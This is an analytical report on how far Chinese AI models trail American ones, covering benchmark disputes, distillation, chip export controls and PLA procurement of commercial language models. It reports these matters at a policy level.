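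Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of its index in that period was American. This contradicts Stanford's account of a lead that changed hands, probably because the two groups used different tests. Epoch's data do fit the Pentagon's judgement that Chinese developers narrowed the gap somewhat during 2024. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, scored higher on the index than o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

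The Chinese state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap was around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Stanford's figure from the spring also rounds to 3 per cent, so the claim may not reflect a new measurement.

### Whose tests count

According to DeepSeek's own data, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI checked whether it had set the model up badly, and ruled this out by reproducing DeepSeek's score on a set of graduate-level science questions. The results differed because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish, as every developer does, while CAISI committed to a list before seeing the results. Moonshot AI's published benchmarks for Kimi K3 were similarly favourable. Of the 35 that scaling01 (2026) counted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat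 Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

One common explanation is that Chinese developers train their models to do well on public tests. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also train a model on similar questions without cheating outright. Private tests make both more difficult. CAISI's results for V4 at first seem to fit this explanation, because V4 was far behind on the two tests that developers could not have seen in full. The percentages in the table are the share of tasks solved.

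| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | No result | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 74% | 79% |
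| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 92% | 99% |

But the largest difference between V4 and GPT-5.5 is in the hacking puzzles, which CAISI describes elsewhere as a public benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, does about as well as V4 on the public software test and about as badly on the private one, so the pattern is not limited to Chinese models. Less capable models in general may do well on familiar kinds of question and fall behind on long or unusual tasks. Or American developers may be training their smaller models towards the public tests too.

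A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models trained on the outputs of American ones seem comparable only "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently so, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skills as a counterexample. Later results for GLM-5.3 support Lebovic's argument, at least in cyber, because Irregular, Anthropic and two governments found strong abilities using tests that Z.ai did not choose.

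Private tests have their own problems. Outsiders can't check whether PortBench's tasks are fair or well marked, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. CAISI also ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but sent its questions to the OpenAI and Anthropic models through commercial cloud services. So an American company could, in principle, see questions that a Chinese company never would, though there is no sign that any company has taken advantage of this. NIST is nevertheless putting more effort into private testing. In July 2026 it announced a new platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

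Small choices in the test setup also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used Z.ai's recommended instructions for formatting answers. Without them, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a larger difference than that between V4 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics sets. UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because its staff did not look for ways to get the best performance from each one.

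### Models that the public cannot use

Published lags usually run from one public release to another, but companies may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If an American company finished a model in January and released it in April, and a Chinese company finished and released a matching model in August, the published lag would be four months but the real lag would be seven. Chinese companies may also delay releases, so the published lag understates the real one only if American companies wait longer. Nobody outside the companies has good data on these delays.

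Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Anthropic gave it only to selected users but allowed CAISI to test it. It scored 80 per cent on PortBench, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8, which anyone could pay to use. GLM-5.2 was 38 percentage points behind Mythos Preview and 19 behind Opus 4.8, so the size of the gap depends on which model counts as the frontier. The lag in time depends less on this choice, because GLM-5.2's overall abilities matched those of a model from December 2025, whatever more powerful models American companies had built since.

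For military purposes, models on restricted release may matter more than public ones, because a government could get access to a model that ordinary customers cannot buy.

### Is the lag shrinking or growing?

Few evaluators have measured the lag more than once with similar methods.

| Evaluator | Comparison | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | China and the US, overall | About 8 months (April 2026) | About 6 months (June 2026) |
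| UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 10 months (January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |

The last row, from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), is the only one in which the lag grew. The one-month increase is too small to mean much, given the index's margins of error. CAISI's decrease is also doubtful because the tests changed. The British cyber result is the best evidence of a trend because UK AISI used a subset of its short tasks specifically to compare new models with old ones.

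The gap in ability may have changed differently from the lag in time. Edwards and Emberson also found that open models were 8 points behind on average on the Epoch index. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, closed models would need about seven months to gain 8 points, but open models lagged by only four months. The averages need not convert exactly, but the mismatch suggests that closed models were improving unusually fast in early 2026. UK AISI had the same impression in cyber, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen.

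The mismatch between months and points may help explain why commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from similar facts. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interprets V4's eight-month lag as a sign that Chinese models are losing ground. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, expresses surprise that American companies can't pull away despite having far more resources. Either reaction is compatible with a lag that has mostly stayed between four and eight months while both countries' models improved rapidly. The evidence that the lag is shrinking is reasonably good in cyber and weak elsewhere.

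### What these tests leave out

In these benchmarks, the models solved mathematics problems, answered science questions, fixed and rewrote software, completed puzzles and attacked simulated computer networks. None of the benchmarks measures flying, targeting or fighting, so the models did not have to recognise a camouflaged tank, keep an aircraft level in wind or navigate after losing a satellite signal.

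Apart from the help a good programming model could give a drone's engineers, the closest link to weapons is The Last Ones. It partly resembles mission planning, because the model must pursue one goal through many steps that depend on each other. But the simulated network has no defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, whereas a drone unit planning an attack has to expect the enemy to respond.

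A model in The Last Ones can also process up to 100 million tokens per run, far more than a drone approaching its target would have time to process. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are built for data centres, and scaling01 puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. The published lags therefore describe models that would have to run offboard and communicate with a small drone by radio. The lag for models small enough to run onboard could be quite different. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and finding and hitting a moving vehicle has much less in common with cyber tasks than mathematics or coding does.

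## Why has the gap narrowed, and what could widen it?

Chinese developers have caught up partly through their own engineering, partly with American chips, and partly by training their models on answers from American models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributed. American officials tend to stress the copying, but the engineering is easier to confirm because Chinese developers publish papers and model weights that other researchers can check.

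### Engineering, competition and open publication

The best-known example of efficient training is DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from January 2025. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributes its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. If a program can check the answers, as it can in much of mathematics and coding, the developer doesn't need anyone else's worked solutions. Fedasiuk also credits Moonshot AI for its own work on swarms of AI agents that share a task.

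Efficiency by itself doesn't close a gap. If DeepSeek publishes a method that doubles what each chip can do, American companies can use it too, and they have more chips. The method helps China catch up only if American companies already had something similar and kept it secret, or are slow to adopt it.

Open publication also saves Chinese developers from repeating each other's work. Most release their code and weights, and Luong argues that this lets them innovate close to the frontier despite little computing power. A company in Hangzhou can start from a Beijing rival's model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each have to discover most things for themselves.

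Chinese companies also compete fiercely. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies also poach each other's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions. Competition pushes developers to improve quickly, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. But the price cuts destroy profits that could have paid for training, and American companies compete hard too. Competition is therefore probably a better explanation for why China has several good developers than for why they are only months behind.

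### State support

The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded American federal and state funding, but that private investment in American AI companies was vastly larger. According to Lin, more than thirty provincial governments back competing companies, often in tension with Beijing's priorities. Anhui province's AI plan gives competition with other regions as its reason for investing.

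In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in a joint report on Chinese AI models that leading Chinese developers were absorbing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies said that China was using state policy and capital to kill off competitors.

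Subsidies can keep a company in business while it gives its models away, but they explain why Chinese models are cheap and popular better than they explain why the models are so capable. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's national programmes as aiming to use AI in factories, hospitals and government services rather than to build human-level AI first.

### Five ways to cope with scarce chips

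The Department of Defense wrote that a shortage of accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, still held back Chinese AI in 2024. Its officials identified at least five ways China was trying to cope.

| Method | The Pentagon's example |
|---|---|
| Getting more from lower-grade chips | DeepSeek researchers said in 2024 that better software and hardware arrangements had substantially improved their cluster of Nvidia A100 chips |
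| Stockpiling before new controls | DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, collected about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips; Huawei stored about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory |
| Buying through shell companies and middlemen | Huawei obtained about two million processor dies for its Ascend 910B chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC |
| Making chips in China | Huawei's founder said that a group of companies aimed to bring 70 per cent of the necessary supply chain into China by 2028 |
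| Acquiring foreign knowledge | Government institutions sought staff and designs from leading chip companies, legally and illegally, to help Chinese firms copy foreign chips |

The first three could help with the models of 2024 and 2025, while domestic factories and reverse engineering take longer to produce results. A stockpile helps for only a few years, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity.

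Smuggling may have become more important than stockpiling. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, at least fifteen times DeepSeek's stockpile. The estimate could be far off because nobody can count smuggled chips accurately, but known cases show that large diversions are at least plausible. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and some of the chips involved may have gone to China.

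### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes a large number of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It may then throw out any that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. Finally, it trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

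L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability that the student gives to that token. If the student gives "therefore" a 2 per cent chance of being the next word and the teacher wrote "therefore", training raises that probability. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions the way the teacher does.

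A developer can distil a closed model because it needs only the text the teacher model generates, not its weights. Any paying customer can collect this text through the model's application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Fedasiuk points out that every AI laboratory distils models, including American laboratories that use their own large models to train smaller ones.

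*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) illustrates the savings from distillation with a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. Elbaum describes Llama as the teacher, but it was the student, trained on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Distillation is a cheap way to improve a model that someone has already trained at much greater expense.

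A model trained on another model's answers learns best what those answers cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. On the ExploitBench hacking test, Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent. Anthropic's safety filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a developer collecting Claude's answers would get plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. The British and American testers had switched off such safeguards on the American models, so they measured skills that an ordinary customer could hardly have copied.

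This explanation fits Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits. The House committees compare GLM-5.3's ability to that of Mythos Preview, and Z.ai would have found it hard to distil a model it couldn't buy. Z.ai may have used reinforcement learning instead, since a program can check whether an exploit works. Kimi K3 may simply have struggled with long tasks, as weaker models generally do.

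Long tasks are also hard to distil. The teacher's examples mostly show what to do after the teacher's own earlier steps, so they may not cover what to do once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made. Steering a drone would be even harder to learn from a chatbot's answers, because those answers contain no record of how an aircraft responds to its controls in wind.

### What Americans allege

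Accusations of distillation became prominent after DeepSeek released R1. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, press reports soon suggested that OpenAI had found evidence of improper copying. In April 2025, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of sending millions of requests to Claude from thousands of fraudulent accounts.

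Senior officials made similar claims after the release of Kimi K3. On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot AI had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while avoiding detection. Kratsios also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls. If so, Moonshot AI had less need to copy Fable to make up for a lack of computing power.

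In their November 2026 report, the House committees go beyond these accusations against particular companies. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the data Chinese developers train on. They cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committees say they consulted American AI developers, security executives, federal agencies and academics, and they name no Chinese developer among their sources.

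Fraudulent accounts are good evidence that a company collected outputs from American models, but they don't show how much its own models improved as a result. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the outputs, and only the Chinese developers have the data to do it. Watermarks are weaker evidence because text written by American models is all over the internet, so traces of it can end up in a Chinese model without a secret campaign.

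Fedasiuk accepts that some Chinese companies committed systematic fraud and wants Washington to punish it. But he thinks distillation explains less of their success than many people in Washington would like to believe, and that stopping it would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. This seems the most reasonable reading of the public evidence. Distillation alone can't easily explain GLM-5.3's exploits or R1's new training method, but it could well have saved Chinese developers months of work on general conversation and programming.

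### Does distillation erode the Pentagon's advantage?

Some of the Pentagon's most advanced systems, including the intelligence system Maven and Anduril's battle-management software, Lattice, are built on commercial American models. The American lead in models therefore gives the Pentagon an advantage. Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that this advantage may disappear before the armed forces have finished building a new model into their systems, because distillation lets Chinese companies copy the model soon after its release.

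Elbaum concedes that distillation's contribution would be hard to measure, but he infers that it must be large because the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 15 per cent. That inference is weaker if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right about smuggled chips. Elbaum's main evidence that the gap has closed is Stanford's figure of 2.7 per cent, down from 17 per cent in 2023. That figure comes from votes on Arena, which are a poor guide to how well a model can plan an attack.

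A bigger problem is that the Chinese military also needs time to build a model into its systems. Suppose an American company releases a model in January, a Chinese company matches it in July, and each country's armed forces take nine months to put such a model into service. The Pentagon's system is ready in October and the PLA's the following April, so the Pentagon is still six months ahead. In general:

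Lead in service = lag between models + (PLA's integration time − Pentagon's integration time)

If the Pentagon took fifteen months to field a new model and the PLA took nine, the American lead would be gone even though Chinese models still lagged by six months. Elbaum accepts that access to a frontier model is necessary but not sufficient, and that the armed forces still have to integrate, test and deploy it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly suggests that the American military edge may depend on how fast the country builds, adopts and fields new technology.

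Elbaum proposes placing Pentagon staff inside AI companies and paying the companies to give the armed forces exclusive access for a period before each release. A recent executive order already allows early federal access of up to 30 days. In the example above, the full 30 days would add a month to the Pentagon's lead, while cutting its integration time from nine months to five would add four months. The argument applies mainly to headquarters software because, according to The Cipher Brief, most military AI systems work only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut.

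### Chip controls and Chinese production in late 2026

The US government has tightened controls on AI chips since October 2022, but not steadily. In April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

On 19 November 2026, the US government closed a major gap in its chip export controls. Chinese companies had needed a licence to obtain restricted chips, but they could often rent the same chips in data centres abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) now requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will give Chinese companies significant computing power, wherever the data centre is. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days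 to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because officials think chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted.

The same bureau has been making other sales easier. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals for sales of the H200, a better chip than the H20. A Chinese company could therefore find it harder to rent advanced chips abroad but easier to buy some of them at home.

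Chinese factories can't yet make chips that could replace Nvidia's. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in 2026 that China could not make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield (the share of chips in a production run that work) or sophistication it needed, and that this left its companies dependent on foreign cloud computing. Beijing put $47.5 billion into the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024, but the Department of Defense still described the industry as dependent on older manufacturing processes and held back by problems in combining different components into one package. The target of 70 per cent by 2028 is weak evidence of what will happen, because it comes from the founder of a company that would benefit from state support.

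### Training, serving users and running on a vehicle

Whether a chip shortage matters depends on what the chips are used for. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, and producing an answer takes about two per parameter for each token. The examples below are invented and assume that an H200 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

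| Use | Example | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 100 billion parameters active at a time, 20 trillion tokens of text | 5,000 H200s for about 70 days |
| Running it for many users | 10 million people, each receiving 40,000 tokens a day | At least 2,300 H200s, all the time |
| Running a small model on a vehicle | 2 billion parameters, a plan of 100 tokens | One small processor, for under a second of arithmetic |

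Export controls restrict training most. Training requires thousands of advanced chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips usually have to be close together and are hard to hide. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. The training run in the table would take about 15 months on 760 H200s, and the model would be well behind the frontier by then.

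Running a finished model for users can take many chips too, but a company can spread the work over many sites and use older hardware. The limit also covers data centres that work together as one, so a company couldn't avoid it by dividing a large cluster between two connected buildings. Separate sites that each serve their own customers might stay below it. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and serve users from abroad. Publishing a model openly further reduces the computing its developer must provide, because people who download the model run it on their own computers.

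The American export rule barely affects a model that runs on a vehicle, because a drone carries one small computer whose memory and speed limit the model far more than the rule does. Controls on training could still affect drones indirectly, because developers often distil small models from large ones, and a weaker large model usually produces a weaker small one. But the PLA could also use a small open-weight model that someone else has already trained, including an American one.

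### What could change the lag

Tighter controls would probably widen the gap, though not immediately. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get licences or cut off their Chinese customers, and models already in training may be released months after that. Large sales of H200s to China would narrow the gap. An article in Lawfare warns that tighter controls also make Chinese companies more dependent on state resources, and so more willing to follow the state's priorities. In that case, China might have weaker models but more developers willing to work with the PLA.

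American companies could also withhold their best models, which would prevent Chinese developers from training on those models' outputs. The true lag might then grow while the published lag, which counts only released models, shrank. Withholding models would cost the companies revenue they need to pay for the next round of training, so Elbaum wants the government to compensate them.

Chinese developers may close their models too. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicts that China's most powerful models will probably not stay free to download. The House committees report that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Closure would end the free exchange of methods that has helped Chinese companies keep up, unless they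 kept sharing methods with each other. It would also make the gap harder to measure, because CAISI and UK AISI could no longer download the best Chinese models and test them on their own computers. Comparisons of open and closed models would show China falling behind even if its closed models were keeping up.

AI that speeds up AI research could have the largest effect on the gap. Such research needs computing power to run both the AI researchers and their experiments, which favours the United States. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told Congress that computing power was the most important input to winning the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

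Suppose both countries' models improve by one unit a month and China is six months behind. If AI doubles the American pace and China's stays the same, after a year the difference in ability has tripled from 6 units to 18, but the lag has grown only from six months to nine. If Chinese developers get the same speedup six months after the Americans, the lag after a year is still six months, but the difference has doubled to 12 units.

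## How do Chinese commercial models reach the PLA?

The PLA can use many Chinese language models without the cooperation of the companies that made them. A contractor downloads the weights, installs them on a closed military network and adapts the model to the buyer's work. In public tenders, PLA units have sought models from at least six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, mostly for cyber, intelligence and office work. Only a small part of the public evidence concerns drones or other combat platforms, and much of that part involves AI other than language models.

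### From a download to a closed network

In May 2026, a PLA buyer asked companies to comment on a plan to run four families of models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax) on a military network without internet access. Two House committees cited the request in their November 2026 report on Chinese AI, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A contractor can carry open weights into such a network on a disk. The developer then can't see what the PLA asks the model and may never learn that the PLA has it.

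The PLA has to provide its own computers to run the models. At the usual precision, each parameter takes up two bytes of memory, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 gigabytes for its weights and one with 70 billion needs about 140. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a May 2025 request by a PLA laboratory for sixteen H100s, which American export controls cover. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for six copies of both models' weights, so the laboratory probably planned to train the models further or run several copies. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the model that DeepSeek made by training Llama, an American model from Meta, on R1's answers.

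Chinese chips can also run military language models. In 2023, DataExa launched a military model called Tianji, which comes in sizes from 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters and can work alongside DeepSeek. According to China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, the largest version appears to need six Huawei Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. A single server could provide that total of 384 gigabytes, which is enough to hold the model's weights of about 260 gigabytes. A headquarters could therefore run a fairly large model without a data centre, but a small drone could not.

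Next, the contractor adapts the model. It can extend the model's original training with military documents, so that the model learns their vocabulary and formats, or leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to a searchable store of documents. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and the defence industry were probably prioritising models trained further for intelligence work, because general-purpose models had proved limited in that work. It also judged that they had very likely used both Chinese and foreign models, including some from Meta and OpenAI.

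Small private firms do much of the work of bringing Chinese commercial models to the PLA. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, examined PLA procurement notices and found that private companies had won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that is cleared for classified projects and builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips. DeepSeek need not be a party to such a contract or earn anything from it.

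### Military-civil fusion at work

Deng Xiaoping introduced an earlier policy of civil-military integration in 1978 to have state arms makers help the civilian economy by producing ordinary goods. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007, also moves civilian technology to the military, through the five channels that the Pentagon named.

Military researchers can use conferences to show developers and contractors what they want from a model. Researchers from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology presented at least two papers on DeepSeek at the 2025 China Command and Control Conference, one on military command and the other on interpreting radar and radio signals. Research funding can pay for adaptations with few commercial buyers. Central and local governments have subsidised work on models small enough for drones and satellites, according to *Chinese military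 used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026).

Industry associations can help a private firm qualify as a supplier. The China Electronics Standardization Association created a framework to promote Chinese-made computing products, and Cheung and Lau report that 100 Trust is the only wholly private company in it. State laboratories sell directly to the PLA. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 AI-related contracts worth $19.8 million in 2023 and 2024. One of them, the Institute of Automation, holds patents on drone swarms and air combat algorithms.

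Industrial parks give start-ups laboratory space, staff and investors that they would struggle to find alone. The Department of Defense describes this arrangement in its account of Chinese biotechnology. Transfers within parks are harder to trace than those through the other channels, because tenants can share ideas without signing a contract.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It focuses on the 338 organisations that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", companies that don't report any state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions did, but their contracts averaged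 only about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned firms.

Private companies can evidently enter the market, but state firms keep the larger contracts. The most successful private bidder was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. It won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for decision support. McFaul and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether military-civil fusion caused any of this. Companies have other reasons to bid, since a small public contract can lead to larger ones that the PLA never advertises. The notices also cover robots and virtual reality as well as language models, so the totals don't measure PLA spending on LLMs.

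### Training on American models' answers

Chinese military researchers have also distilled closed American models, though on a smaller scale than American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for a July 2026 investigation, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed more than 60 of them. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen further military cases.

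Researchers at PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing, wanted a model that could handle sensitive software code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. According to their 2025 paper, they therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. That model could then work entirely inside military networks. The code they gave GPT-3.5 was presumably not classified.

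Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for a model that sorts social media posts. Cheung believes that military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. These two cases look more modest than that. GPT-3.5 was more than two years old by 2025, and Haiku was the smallest model in its family. An old or small model was apparently good enough for summarising code and labelling posts, so the researchers would have gained little from a Chinese model that had closed the last few months of the gap with US models.

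AsiaOne also describes two projects closer to weapons. In 2024, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology distilled an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so that it could analyse live video and help with navigation and targeting when communications failed. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and uncrewed submarines. Both projects used distillation to shrink software that interprets images or recognises targets, so neither is evidence that an American chatbot's abilities ended up in a Chinese drone.

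PLA researchers have begun to worry about others copying their models. In January 2026, researchers at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to hide the logic that a model's public answers can reveal.

### What PLA units have asked for

A paper or patent shows that someone was interested in an idea. A tender is stronger evidence because it shows that a unit intended to buy something, and an award notice shows that a supplier won the contract. None of these documents shows that the product arrived, worked or entered service.

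The House committees, like McFaul and Bresnick, describe PLA notices that name a commercial language model, ten in all. McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from three years. The committees examined military purchasing records in a wider inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models.

| Use | Notices | What the PLA units wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 2 | DeepSeek for ranges where staff practise attacking computer systems (March 2025 and July 2026) |
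| Intelligence and influence | 3 | DeepSeek for translation, extracting information and comparing images (August 2025); DeepSeek and Qwen for the electromagnetic and infrared research (May 2025); DeepSeek for "psychological attack" and propaganda |
| Planning and command | 1 | Servers for development work with Qwen and DeepSeek on a command information system (January 2026) |
| Administration and software | 2 | GLM on an office network (October 2024); four model families for writing software and building AI agents (May 2026) |
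| Medicine | 1 | DeepSeek or Qwen to write and check medical records and help with clinical decisions (July 2026) |
| Unmanned systems | 1 | A DeepSeek-based system to command an "unmanned cluster" |

Only one of the ten directly concerns combat platforms. The two cyber notices may belong to the same project, since both specify "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which would reduce the count to nine. The cyber range is a training facility, and the committees did not identify a real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

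The one-in-ten figure is not an estimate of how the PLA divides its spending on LLMs, because the House committees and CSET chose examples that bore on their own arguments, about Chinese software in American companies and about chip controls. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 but did not count them by task, because some contained too little detail and others covered several tasks.

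In the unmanned cluster, DeepSeek would probably run offboard and divide tasks among the vehicles, because a system that commands a whole group doesn't have to run on each vehicle. This is one job an LLM might plausibly help with. McFaul and Bresnick don't report whether anyone delivered the system.

The PLA is also seeking drone control software that has no apparent connection with LLMs, so better chatbots would make little difference to its development. Probasco and colleagues found one request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another for coordination software that supports deep reinforcement learning. McFaul and colleagues found that Harbin Engineering University, one of seven universities with long-standing ties to the defence industry, had won a contract to develop a model for reorganising the missions of underwater drones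 that keep their own formation.

Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study, so their results can't show how much the PLA wants such machines. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. But the budgets may understate what the PLA gets for its money, because open-weight models are free to download. A small contract could put a capable model into an office, though perhaps not across a whole army.

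In their requests for planning software, PLA units asked for systems that could predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media, and help commanders plan their response. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees such systems as a way to make up for weaknesses among its officers. The requests predate DeepSeek's release of R1, so the interest in planning software doesn't depend on China's recent progress. Readers can't check the wording because the requests are no longer online and CSET doesn't cite them individually.

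### How the 2025 reports reached the headlines

An earlier Reuters investigation, published in October 2025, drew on hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. It found DeepSeek in about a dozen tenders from PLA-linked bodies that year, according to Taiwan News. Cheung and Lau counted "dozens" of such documents over six months. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's procurement website publishes each day, though most of those have nothing to do with AI.

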